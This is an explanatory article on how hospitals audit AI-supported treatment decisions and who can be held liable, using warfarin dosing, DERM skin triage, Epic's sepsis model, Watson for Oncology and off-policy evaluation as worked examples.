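# Auditing AI-supported treatment decisions in hospitals, and the liability pressures behind it

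## What an audit of AI treatment advice examines, and who can be held liable

A clinical decision-support system is software that uses a patient's data to give a clinician a warning, a risk estimate or a recommendation. Hospitals use such systems to suggest drug doses, compare treatments and flag patients who may need urgent intervention. A physician normally makes the final decision, and a decision not to follow the system's recommendation is called an override. An AI-supported treatment decision is any treatment choice a physician makes after seeing the system's output, including an override.

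Clinical audit and negligence law are both relevant to AI-supported treatment decisions, but they developed around decisions that clinicians made without a machine's advice. Hospitals use clinical audit to measure their care against a standard and correct any shortfalls. Negligence law is the main way an injured patient can claim compensation.

### The audit cycle

The Healthcare Quality Improvement Partnership (HQIP) commissions national clinical audits in England on behalf of the National Health Service. HQIP's *Using Clinical Audit in Commissioning Healthcare Services* (2017) sets out a cycle of four stages. Staff first choose an aspect of care and an evidence-based standard. They then collect data and compare practice with the standard. Next, they change whatever caused the shortfall, which is often the hard part because the data can show a shortfall without showing its cause. Finally,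 they measure again, and the cycle is incomplete until this second measurement shows better compliance.

HQIP's *Criteria and indicators of best practice in clinical audit* (2012) adds that the clinicians under review should agree on a measurable standard in advance. Auditors should use a sample large enough to give meaningful results and, where necessary, adjust for differences in how ill the patients were. The action plan should state who will do what, and by when.

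Warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, is a convenient example. Physicians track its effect with a blood test, the international normalized ratio (INR), which is about 1 in a person not taking the drug and rises as the blood takes longer to clot. For most patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart, the target is 2.0 to 3.0. A lower INR makes clots more likely, and a higher one makes bleeding more likely. The right dose is hard to find. *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy* (Fülöp, Tóth and colleagues, 2025) attributes 40–50% of the variation between patients to two genes and reports that only 55–65% of patients stay in range under ordinary care.

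Suppose a hospital adopts the standard that a patient with two low readings in a row, and no temporary cause for them, gets a higher dose and a new test within two weeks. Auditors pull 200 records and find that physicians met the standard in 140. In most of the other 60, the results arrived after the clinic had closed. The hospital reroutes results that arrive after hours and pulls another 200 records six months later.

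Auditing health professionals' practice and giving them feedback improves it modestly. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, updated in 2026, reviews 292 randomised trials in which health professionals received measurements of their own practice. Compared with no feedback, feedback increased desired practice by a median of 2.7 percentage points and a weighted mean of 6.2. The effect was larger when feedback covered individuals rather than teams, compared them with top performers and included an action plan. The review includes trials only up to June 2020, so it offers evidence about the method in general but little about its use on AI advice.

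### What the software gives the physician

The oldest systems apply fixed rules. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, studied one in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. The system checked each drug order against a commercial database of rules about age, allergy, dose, drug interactions and kidney function, and it raised 39,286 alerts across 374,133 orders. These alerts were passive, meaning that a line of text appeared and the physician could carry on. An active alert blocks the order until the physician clicks a button or types a reason. Such a rule might warn that a new antibiotic interacts with warfarin. It would not normally calculate the right dose for the patient, but an auditor can at least read the rule.

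A predictive model learns from past patients to estimate a number. In *AI-WAR*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a model of the same name at two hospitals in Changsha, China. It uses a patient's age, height, weight, the two genes, two interacting drugs, and earlier doses and INR readings to calculate an adjusted dose, which the physician consults before deciding. After matching, patients on AI-WAR spent a median of 81.3% of the time with their INR in range, against 48.7% for the comparison group. But patients chose their own group, and the software also reminded them to get tested, so the difference cannot all be attributed to the dosing advice.

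Some models predict the effects of treatment options without recommending one. *Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs*, a 2026 review, describes a system that uses four days of doses and readings to give the clinician a table of the expected INR at each possible dose. This complicates an audit because a physician choosing from the table has no single recommendation to follow or override.

*Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (Al-Horani and Tadesse, 2026) contrasts the bounded outputs of earlier models, such as a risk probability, with the clinical narratives, ranked diagnoses and long-term management plans that language models generate. Such text can describe more of the patient's situation than a number can, but it can also be generic. In *ChatGPT and Gemini in warfarin counseling* (2025), four cardiovascular surgery experts assessed the two chatbots' answers to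 common warfarin questions, and the answers were standard recommendations that took no account of a patient's age, other drugs or bleeding history. The chatbots had no access to a chart, so the study is weak evidence about an adviser that a hospital has connected to its records. Text is also difficult to audit, because advice such as "consider a modest increase" is hard to score as right or wrong, and the same question may produce different wording the next day.

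### One dose, four combinations

A 72-year-old man with atrial fibrillation comes to a hospital's warfarin clinic. He takes 5 mg a day. His INR is 1.6, the same as at his last visit. The software recommends 5.5 mg.

If he has taken every tablet and nothing else has changed, the advice is right. But suppose that the day before, another doctor started him on co-trimoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect, and the prescription has not reached the software. His INR is about to rise anyway, so the same advice is wrong. The physician can accept or reject the advice in either case.

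The table's last column gives the count for each combination in the Seoul study, where a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the charts behind 382 alerts. Those alerts were rule-based and concerned other drugs, but they are sorted the same way.

| Advice | Physician's response | In the warfarin case | What the hospital can learn | Seoul alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Followed | The dose rises and the INR moves into range | Software and physician both did their part | 13 |
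| Right | Overridden | The INR stays low and the risk of a clot continues | The physician discarded good advice, and someone should find out why | 15 |
| Wrong | Followed | The dose rises on top of the antibiotic, and the risk of bleeding with it | The error got past the person who was there to catch it | 8 |
| Wrong | Overridden | The physician notices the antibiotic and leaves the dose alone | The physician caught the error, but the software still needs repair | 340 |

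The reviewers could not classify the remaining six.

Summarizing this table with a single rate is misleading. Physicians in Seoul overrode 92.9% of alerts, but 340 of the 355 overrides were justified because the alerts were irrelevant to the patient. The override rate also doesn't show that physicians overrode 15 of the 28 correct alerts, which is more worrying. Concordance, the share of cases in which system and clinician chose the same treatment, counts the man who got 5.5 mg on top of his antibiotic as a success. It therefore hides automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking.

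An auditor also cannot tell from the outcome which of the four combinations occurred, because each can end with or without a bleed. *Quality of vitamin K antagonist control and outcomes in atrial fibrillation patients* (Mearns, White and colleagues, 2014) pooled studies that reported an INR around the time of an adverse event, and only 42% of the bleeds occurred at an INR above 3.0. *SAIL study of stroke, systemic embolism and bleeding outcomes with warfarin anticoagulation* (2023) followed about 35,000 patients and reported 3.4 bleeds per 100 patient-years under adequate INR control and 4.8 under poor control. Even the higher rate is only about one bleed a month among 250 patients. A hospital that investigates only the bleeds will therefore miss nearly every wrong dose and spend much of its time on patients whose dose was fine.

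It will also miss the harm caused when a physician rejects advice they should have taken. *Out-of-range INR values and outcomes among new warfarin patients* (Nelson, Wang and colleagues, 2014) found that US veterans had 10.3 ischaemic strokes (strokes from a blocked artery) per 100 patient-years while their INR was below 2, against 1.3 while it was in range. Several of its authors worked for Janssen, which sells a competitor to warfarin, and the study could not randomise anyone to a low INR. The gap is still too large to dismiss, so a physician who keeps the dose at 5 mg has not necessarily taken the cautious option.

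So the auditor has to judge the advice on what the hospital knew, or should have known, when the software gave it. This requires a reference standard, the judgement or outcome against which the auditor scores a recommendation as right or wrong, and good ones are hard to find. The Seoul reviewers worked independently before resolving their disagreements, and their agreement on whether the physician had responded properly was only fair (a kappa of 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Li and colleagues count a predicted dose as accurate if it falls within 20% of what the physician prescribed, but they validated their model on patients whose physicians had been consulting the software's suggestions, so the test is partly circular.

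### The records an auditor needs

To place the man's visit in the table six months later, an auditor needs:

- the version of the system, since an update may change the dose it recommends for an identical patient
- the input data as the software received them, with times (this is where the missing antibiotic would come to light)
- the output exactly as the screen displayed it, with any warning or confidence figure
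- the physician's response and the reason for it
- the treatment given, because a physician who rejects 5.5 mg may keep 5 mg or may prescribe 7
- the outcome, which here means the next INR readings as well as any bleed or clot.

Hospitals do not collect all of this by default. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) points out that the audit logs of electronic health records timestamp what staff do in the record but do not capture the use of AI models. The paper proposes MedLog, a protocol that creates an entry each time a model runs. Each entry has nine fields: a header, the model and its version, the user, the patient or other target, the inputs, internal artifacts such as reasoning traces, the outputs that people saw, the outcomes, and user feedback. Staff or software can add the last items weeks later. No field is reserved for a physician's reason for overriding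 the model, so it would be recorded only if the physician offered it as feedback.

Reviewers could not judge the six Seoul cases because passive alerts do not ask clinicians for a reason. Where a system does ask for one, auditors still have to check it. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) surveys work in which reviewers accepted an entry such as "will monitor as recommended" only after comparing it with the chart and the guidelines.

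Logs can also be wrong about how physicians responded to an alert. The log showed that physicians had overridden 200 of the 382 Seoul alerts. The charts showed 355 overrides, because many physicians had dropped the order when the alert appeared and then entered the same order again within 48 hours.

### Software, physician, hospital

The man's bleed could have been caused by the software, the physician's use of it, or the hospital's governance, and finding no fault in one does not rule out fault in the others. An audit of the software checks whether its doses are right for patients like him. An audit of the physician's use checks whether she looked for new drugs before accepting the dose, and whether she does so habitually. An audit of governance examines who at the hospital connected the software to the pharmacy records, who trained the staff, who approves updates, and who would notice if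 the advice got worse.

Governance includes local validation, which means testing a system on the hospital's own patients before relying on it there. Fülöp and colleagues describe a dosing model whose average error in its internal test was 1.0 mg, compared with 1.3 mg for physicians. On outside patients, the average error was 1.8 mg for both. Governance also has to deal with drift, a change over time in patients, data or practice that alters how well a system performs. Al-Horani and Tadesse argue that audits should cover the workflow, people and organisation around the model as well as the model itself. Their proposal has no trial behind it, but the missing antibiotic example supports it, because the model may have computed the correct dose for the data it had.

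### Who can be liable

A patient who sues for negligence has to prove four things: a duty of care on the defendant's part, conduct that did not meet the standard of care, an injury resulting from that conduct, and actual damage. For a clinician, the standard of care is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician in the circumstances.

An auditor does not need to show that a patient was harmed or that the AI's advice caused the harm. If a physician followed wrong advice and no harm resulted, the audit still records the error, although a court would have no basis for finding anyone liable.

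Causation is hard to prove even when a patient is injured, because patients on warfarin can bleed at the right dose too. Nelson and colleagues estimate that an INR above 3 multiplies the risk of major bleeding by 1.55. If that ratio is causal, the high INR accounts for about 35% of bleeds at such readings (0.55 divided by 1.55), which falls short of the "more likely than not" standard common in civil courts. For ischaemic stroke at an INR below 2, the ratio is 7.6, so the share is 87%. On these crude averages, a patient who had a stroke after a physician wrongly rejected the dose increase would have an easier case on causation than one who bled at a high INR. A patient's own readings can completely change that assessment. An INR of 7 on the day of the bleed would be far stronger evidence than any average.

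The physician is the most direct target of a liability claim. According to Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024), a policy brief on US law, the patient must show that the decision to follow or depart from the model was unreasonable. Physicians ordinarily check for interacting drugs before raising a warfarin dose, so one who skipped that step is exposed to liability whatever the software recommended. But a wrong decision is not necessarily negligent. If the other doctor never recorded the antibiotic and the patient did not mention it, a competent physician might well have prescribed 5.5 mg.

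A hospital can be liable in two ways. Under vicarious liability, it answers for the negligence of its employees or agents, even if it did nothing wrong itself. Many physicians in American hospitals are independent contractors, and in those cases the patient may have to show that the hospital presented the physician as its own. Under direct negligence, the hospital is liable for its own failures, such as poor selection, training or supervision. These could include buying the dosing software without testing it or leaving it unconnected to the pharmacy records, though the extent of a hospital's duty to check software is unsettled.

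A patient can sue the developer for negligence or under product liability, which holds a maker or seller responsible for harm from a defective product. The defect may be in the design, the manufacture or the warnings, and under strict liability the patient need not prove carelessness. A Stanford HAI brief describes three obstacles to these claims in the United States. Courts have been reluctant to treat software as a product because it is intangible. Most states require the patient to show that a reasonable, safer design was available and that the injury was foreseeable, which is difficult without inspecting the model. Federal law also blocks some state claims over devices that the Food and Drug Administration has cleared. Hospitals can negotiate with the developer beforehand, and the brief recommends that they use the licence agreement to limit their own liability.

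## Retrospective audits that compare recommendations with patient records

In a retrospective audit, auditors take records of past care, find out what the software recommended (or run it on the old data to see what it would have recommended) and score the advice against a reference standard. This puts no patient at risk, and a hospital can do it before switching a system on. But the records hold only what clinicians chose to test, treat and write down, and the results can vary greatly with the reference standard.

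### The medical algorithmic audit

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a five-stage audit procedure: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The stages come from a framework for auditing AI inside the organisations that build it. The paper also draws on failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering technique in which a team lists the ways a process could fail before they happen. Its main example is software that detects hip fractures on X-rays, but the steps transfer easily to a warfarin clinic.

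Scoping produces a statement of what the software is for and what it should achieve. The clinic might write that the software suggests doses for adults with atrial fibrillation, and that it should increase the time patients spend in the target INR range without causing more bleeds. If physicians have also been using it for patients with mechanical heart valves, who often need a higher INR, the auditors can identify that problem before they review any records.

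In the mapping stage, the auditors trace the paths of the data and the patient and ask what could go wrong at each step. Information about the 72-year-old man's co-trimoxazole had to pass from another doctor's prescription to the pharmacy record and then to the dosing software, and could have been lost in either transfer. The auditors then rank the possible failures by a risk priority number, which combines how severe a failure would be, how often it is likely to occur and how likely someone is to notice it in time. The hip-fracture auditors scored severity and frequency from 1 to 4. They left out detection because staff could not easily have noticed most of the failures in the existing workflow, which is itself worrying. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the number as a measure of safety. Auditors can use it only to decide what to look at first, and the technique has known problems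 with reproducibility.

Artifact collection means gathering the model's version and documentation, earlier evaluations and the data for the tests. Liu and colleagues give the training data a low priority, because a model can fit it almost perfectly and still fail on new patients. Auditors usually don't need the code either. They get most of the benefit from submitting new cases and reading the outputs, so hospitals would benefit from securing that access when they buy the software.

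The testing stage begins with exploratory error analysis. Auditors read the known errors, alongside some cases the system got right, and look for what the errors have in common. In the hip-fracture audit, patients with abnormal bones or joints were overrepresented among the errors. The auditors then labelled every such hip in the data. The system's error rate was 2.5% overall and 50% in this group.

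Subgroup tests break the results down by age, sex, ethnicity, hospital site or groups specific to the task. Liu and colleagues illustrate them with a model that detects a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was 0.87. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.94 among patients with a chest drain, which is a treatment for a collapsed lung, and 0.77 among patients without one. The model had therefore partly learned to recognise patients whose doctors had already made the diagnosis. Small groups and repeated comparisons produce false leads, so auditors need to confirm a suspicious result in a larger sample.

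In adversarial testing, auditors deliberately change the inputs. At the warfarin clinic, they could submit the man's record twice, once as the software received it and once with the co-trimoxazole added. If the recommended dose drops, the model handles the interaction and the fault lies in the connection to the pharmacy. If the software still recommends 5.5 mg, the model is at fault. This test takes a few minutes and identifies the fault more clearly than any review of old records could.

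In the reflection stage, the developer and the hospital decide how to act on the results. The developer can retrain the model or change its alert threshold. The hospital usually can't alter the model, but it can require a second check, stop using the software for a group of patients or withdraw it. Liu and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on a minimum level of performance below which the hospital switches the system off. They also want hospitals to report errors that a clinician caught in time, since another hospital may have nobody able to catch them. The auditors then plan the next audit, as in any clinical audit. The procedure is sensible, but it is a proposal with a worked example, not evidence that hospitals using it harm fewer patients.

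### DERM in Birmingham

University Hospitals Birmingham uses DERM, a Skin Analytics system that examines magnified photographs of skin lesions, suggests a diagnosis and recommends either discharge or referral to a dermatologist. DERM gives triage advice, not treatment advice. *The Medical Algorithmic Audit* (Kale, Liu and Denniston, 2022) presents a protocol, without results, for taking DERM through all five stages and interviewing the staff involved.

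*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023), a separate evaluation with co-authors from Skin Analytics, followed 14,500 cases at Birmingham and West Suffolk between July 2021 and October 2022. The reference standard was laboratory examination of tissue for cancers, and a dermatologist's opinion or a laboratory result for everything else. At Birmingham, the first version of DERM labelled 722 of 752 cancers as malignant (96.0%). The next version labelled 178 of 180 as malignant (98.9%) and referred the other two under a different label. It also recognised 73.4% of harmless lesions, compared with 49.4% for the first version.

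A panel of three dermatologists and an AI expert investigated missed cancers. Two were deposits of melanoma beneath the skin with no change at the surface, and the panel concluded that they had never been suitable for the service. The software had classified them as benign, but the failure began when someone accepted them for photographic assessment, which an accuracy figure alone would not have shown.

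The excellent results for the newer version may be partly due to missing data. In a commentary on the evaluation, *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) noted that DERM never assessed 24.7% of the cases and that Thomas and colleagues did not break down the reasons. They also noted that the share of Birmingham cases with a recorded skin cancer fell from 15.9% under the first version to 8.0% under the second, with a similar fall in West Suffolk. Changing the software would not halve the number of people with cancer, and Anderson and colleagues suspect that many patients in the later period were still waiting for a biopsy or its result, in which case some cancers were missing from the count. That seems to me the most natural reading of the figures, and it makes the finding of no cancers among the newer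 version's discharge recommendations much less reassuring.

The evaluation also provides little evidence of how accurate DERM is on darker skin. Staff at Birmingham did not record a skin type for 62.7% of the lesions that the first version assessed. Across both hospitals, only 94 lesions on the two darkest skin types had a final diagnosis, and one of those was a confirmed skin cancer. DERM referred it correctly, but one cancer is too few to estimate a detection rate.

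Accurate triage may not speed up care either. Carson, Fleming and colleagues examined 24 NHS trusts that had introduced an AI triage system for skin lesions (*Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times*). They found no consistent reduction in the share of patients waiting more than 28 days for a diagnosis, and waits got worse at some trusts.

### Epic's sepsis model

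Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The model alerts clinicians, who choose the treatment.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model on their own hospital's records. According to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), they used 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* reports that they discarded warnings that came after a clinician had intervened. The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had advertised 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the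 model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 in which the patient developed sepsis. Only 183 of its correct warnings were for patients whom clinicians had not given timely antibiotics.

Michigan's and Epic's results differ largely because they used different reference standards. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise about whether and when a patient became septic. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Physicians who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so a model can score well by relying on their suspicion, much as the X-ray model relied on chest drains.

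Epic released a revised version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital tunes on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The data came from live use, but the scoring raises the same problems as a retrospective audit. The revised model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model on the same patients. The revised model's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only warnings that came before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

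The new model is better, and often ahead of the clinicians, but it raises many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that used another's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected or receive far more alerts. The results also exclude patients who became septic in the first hour before a blood count was available, who made up 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

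The comparison between versions may make the new one look better than it is. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the revised model as trained on Sepsis-3, the consensus definition that Wong and colleagues used to score both versions. The original was trained on a different definition.

A more general obstacle is that treatment prompted by a warning can prevent the outcome that would have proved the warning right. Suppose a model correctly flags 100 patients who are about to develop sepsis, and early treatment saves 30 of them from organ failure. The records will show 70 correct warnings and 30 false alarms, and the model will appear less accurate the more patients the staff save.

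Warnings can also distort the score in the model's favour. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics around the time the patient's organ function deteriorated. An alert encourages clinicians to do both, so a patient whose kidneys are failing for another reason can count as a correct prediction. Sepsis rates at the four systems stayed close to their historical levels after the new model went live, which makes a large net distortion less likely, though the two effects could partly cancel out. A hospital can avoid both distortions by first running a model without showing anyone its warnings.

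### Watson for Oncology

If outcomes are unreliable, an auditor might compare the software's advice with what good physicians chose. This was the usual way to evaluate Watson for Oncology, a system that IBM no longer sells. It used a cancer patient's details to classify possible treatments as recommended, for consideration or not recommended. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, trained it.

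For *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2018), Somashekhar and colleagues ran 638 breast cancer cases through Watson in 2016 and compared its recommendations with the decisions that a panel of specialists in Bengaluru, India, had made between 2014 and 2016. They reported 93% concordance. A case counted as concordant if the panel's choice was in either of Watson's top two categories, even if Watson ranked another treatment higher.

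The panel also reviewed the cases in which it had disagreed with Watson again, without seeing Watson's answer. This was reasonable because new drugs and guidelines had appeared since the original decisions. But the panel did not reconsider the cases in which it had agreed, so the procedure could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

Concordance varied far more elsewhere. *Concordance Study Between IBM Watson for Oncology and Clinical Practice for Patients with Cancer in China* (Zhou et al., 2019) compared the system's recommendations with physicians' choices for 362 patients. Concordance was 96% for ovarian cancer and 12% for gastric cancer. Chinese oncologists commonly treat gastric cancer with S-1, a drug not approved in the United States, so a system trained in New York would often disagree with them. The 12% figure doesn't show whether patients would have lived longer under the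 system's recommendations or the physicians' choices.

Software can agree with physicians in most cases and still give a lot of bad advice. Suppose that in 100 cases with two possible treatments each, the software and the physicians each choose correctly in 80. Concordance is 100% if they make mistakes in the same 20 cases, but 60% if they never make a mistake in the same case. There may also be several acceptable treatments for a patient, in which case a disagreement need not involve a mistake.

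Concordance is more informative when an auditor wants to know whether software follows its own rules. Gárate, Chausa and colleagues (2026), in *A Governance and Evaluation Framework for Deterministic, Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support*, propose testing antibiotic software on invented cases, each with a correct response fixed in advance. Sometimes the correct response is to give no recommendation, for instance because essential information is missing. They state that this tests the software's behaviour and not its clinical effectiveness. Software that follows poor rules can therefore score 100% and still give poor advice.

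### Sampling and reviewing records

The remaining option is to have experts judge the recommendations one by one. This is slow, so a hospital has to choose which records they read, and many would start with the overrides because someone has already objected to the advice.

Suppose a system made 10,000 recommendations last year, of which physicians accepted 9,000 and overrode 1,000. Reviewers draw a random sample of 200 from each group.

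| Physician's response | All recommendations | Reviewed | Wrong in the sample | Estimated wrong in the whole group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted | 9,000 | 200 | 4 (2%) | 180 |
| Overridden | 1,000 | 200 | 60 (30%) | 300 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 64 (16%) | 480 (4.8%) |

Pooling the samples gives 64 errors in 400 records, or 16%, which is too high because overrides make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the recommendations. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of all recommendations gives (0.9 × 2%) + (0.1 × 30%) = 4.8%, less than a third of the pooled figure.

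In the same samples, physicians rejected about 300 of the 480 wrong recommendations and followed about 180. They also rejected about 700 sound ones. A hospital that reviewed only the overrides would miss the wrong recommendations that physicians followed, which are the errors most likely to have harmed patients.

The 180 is also the least certain estimate, because it rests on four records, each of which stands for 45 recommendations. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 50 to about 450. The hospital could estimate the overall error rate somewhat more precisely by splitting the same 400 reviews into about 290 accepted recommendations and 110 overrides, but it would learn less about the overrides.

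Uneven weights reduce precision. The loss is often measured by the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the example, 400 reviews give about as much information as 244 evenly weighted ones. The loss was much larger in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), in which three intensive-care clinicians reviewed 72 cases where an AI system had predicted whether a patient would die. The researchers deliberately included many wrong predictions, which made up 46% of the sample but 26% of all cases. After they weighted the sample to match the full set of patients, its effective size was 14.6.

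When errors are rare, reviewers' own mistakes can account for much of the measured error rate. If reviewers wrongly mark 2 of every 100 sound recommendations as errors, that alone would produce the 2% error rate among accepted recommendations, and the 180 errors might not exist. The Seoul reviewers agreed only fairly well about physicians' responses to alerts, and dermatologists reviewing DERM's advice did not clearly agree more often. At Birmingham, the company's own dermatologist overturned 502 of the 1,393 discharge recommendations from DERM's first version, but hospital dermatologists then discharged 197 of those 502 patients. The hospital dermatologists sometimes had better photographs, so not all of this is a difference of opinion, but a hospital that relied on one reader would have got a very different error rate depending on which reader it chose.

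The usual remedy is to have two people review each record independently and a third settle disagreements. The hospital should publish the level of agreement before the third reviewer steps in, because the final verdicts don't show how much the first two disagreed. To avoid repeating the mistake made in Bengaluru, it should also send a random selection of records for a second review, including ones that the first reviewers thought were fine.

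Blinding is meant to reduce bias in the reviewers. A reviewer who knows that the man on warfarin bled will find it easier to believe that 5.5 mg was too much, and one who knows that the dose came from a computer may judge it more harshly or more leniently. In the study by Bao and colleagues, the clinicians first made their own predictions from the records, without seeing the system's output or what happened to the patient. They then saw the system's prediction, still without knowing the outcome, and rated it as at least defensible in 182 of 216 reviews. The system was wrong about survival to 90 days in 33 cases, and in 20 of these at least two of the three clinicians had been wrong as well, though an auditor who knew the outcomes might have blamed the system for all 33.

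A warfarin clinic could run a similar audit. The reviewer would read the record as it stood on the day of the visit and write down the range of doses they would accept. They would then see the software's dose and the physician's dose, without labels. Blinding the reviewer this way takes very little effort, though it will sometimes fail because the reviewer may be able to tell from the chart who chose which dose.

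### Estimating the results of treatment that patients did not receive

Expert review can establish that advice was reasonable, but not that patients would have done better by following it, because nobody observes the result of a treatment that wasn't given. If the system recommends 5.5 mg and the physician keeps the patient on 5 mg, the records contain the next INR on 5 mg but not what it would have been on 5.5 mg.

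Off-policy evaluation tries to fill this gap with data from similar patients. A policy, in this context, is a rule that assigns a treatment to each patient, such as "always give the dose the software recommends". The evaluation estimates the average outcome under that policy from records of patients whom physicians treated in their own way. The simplest version uses inverse probability weighting:

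V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ 1{Aᵢ = π(Xᵢ)} / p(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) ] × Yᵢ

Here n is the number of patients, Xᵢ is patient i's record before treatment, Aᵢ is the treatment the patient received and Yᵢ is the outcome. Under the policy, the patient would have received treatment π(Xᵢ). The term 1{Aᵢ = π(Xᵢ)} equals 1 if the two treatments match and 0 if they don't, so only patients whose treatments match count. The probability that physicians would give that treatment to a patient with that record is p(Aᵢ | Xᵢ). Dividing by it gives more weight to patients who received a treatment that physicians rarely give to people like them.

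In a hypothetical audit, the software recommended a higher dose for 1,000 patients with a low INR, of whom 600 were robust and 400 were frail. Physicians raised the dose for 480 of the robust patients, and 360 of them were in range at the next test. They raised it for only 80 of the frail patients, and 40 were in range. The success rate among patients whose dose went up is 400 out of 560, or 71%, but that group contains too few frail patients. To correct for this, each robust patient in it should count 1.25 times (1 divided by 0.8) and each frail one 5 times (1 divided by 0.2). The weighted total is 450 + 200 = 650 successes, so the estimated success rate from following the software for all 1,000 patients is 65%.

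The estimate is valid only if the record contains everything that influenced both the physician's choice and the outcome. For example, physicians may have raised the dose only for frail patients who had a relative to supervise their tablets, without recording this. Half of those patients got into range, but the rate for frail patients in general might have been 30%. The true value of the policy would then be 57%, and nothing in the data would reveal the error. More records don't correct this problem, called hidden confounding, because they omit the same information. It is a particular danger in an audit of overrides, since physicians often override the software because of information it doesn't have.

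The method also fails when too few patients received the treatment the policy recommends. If physicians had raised the dose for only 2 of the 400 frail patients, each of those 2 would carry a weight of 200, and a single INR reading from either would move the estimate by 20 percentage points. If they had raised it for none, the records would contain no information about frail patients on the higher dose. An analyst can detect this problem, unlike hidden confounding, by reporting the effective sample size and the largest weights.

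Matching cases are even rarer when a system makes a sequence of decisions. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs every four hours, and evaluates its recommendations on stored records. If physicians match such a system half the time, fewer than 1 patient in 1,000 will receive the recommended treatment ten times in a row. The estimate for a policy that differs substantially from ordinary practice can then depend on a handful of unusual patients. Hospitals would most like to evaluate such policies, because a system that only agrees with its physicians adds little.

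### Decision2Care

An auditor may also want to know which piece of information led a system to its advice. Language models can explain their advice, but the explanation may leave out the finding that drove it. Bao and colleagues built Decision2Care, which they presented in November 2026, to make that finding easier to identify.

At each step, Decision2Care's model assigns a probability to every option on a list, such as possible diagnoses or the next test to order, rather than writing text. Fixed rules turn the probabilities into actions. For example, one rule selects the most probable action, and another orders a laboratory test if the probability that the patient needs it is at least 0.5. The system logs the question, the information available at that moment, the probabilities and the rule. A complete work-up takes a median of 2.2 seconds, so an auditor can delete a test result, rerun the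 case and see whether the decision changes.

Bao and colleagues ran the system on the records of 546 emergency admissions to a Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases. It made the recorded diagnosis in 86.5% of cases. Agents built on three language models scored between 86.1% and 91.7% and took more than 90 seconds a case. The researchers then removed one kind of evidence at a time from the completed charts. The system was relying mostly on the evidence that guidelines recommend. Removing CT reports lowered accuracy by 24.4 percentage points among the patients who had one. In pancreatitis, removing two enzyme tests that physicians use to diagnose the disease lowered accuracy by 54.1 points. Removing routine blood tests, vital signs or the physical examination changed overall accuracy by 1.3 points or less.

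The method was most useful for examining individual errors. In 269 cases the system's confidence in its diagnosis was 0.70 or higher, and it was wrong in four of them. In each of the four, its confidence had jumped when a single imaging report arrived. One patient had pancreatitis, but the ultrasound report described the findings as compatible with an inflamed gallbladder, and the system adopted that as its diagnosis. When the researchers removed the relevant report, the system reached the recorded diagnosis in three of the four cases. A hospital could require a second review whenever one report accounts for most of the system's confidence.

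One of the four was arguably not a mistake. The patient's scan showed bleeding after a gallbladder operation, and the system diagnosed the bleeding, but the reference standard was the gallbladder disease that had led to the operation.

Removing a result shows what the system depended on, not whether the decision was right. It can also miss a dependence when two reports contain the same misleading statement, because removing either one may change nothing. An auditor might then conclude that neither mattered. Auditors can partly guard against this by removing related results together.

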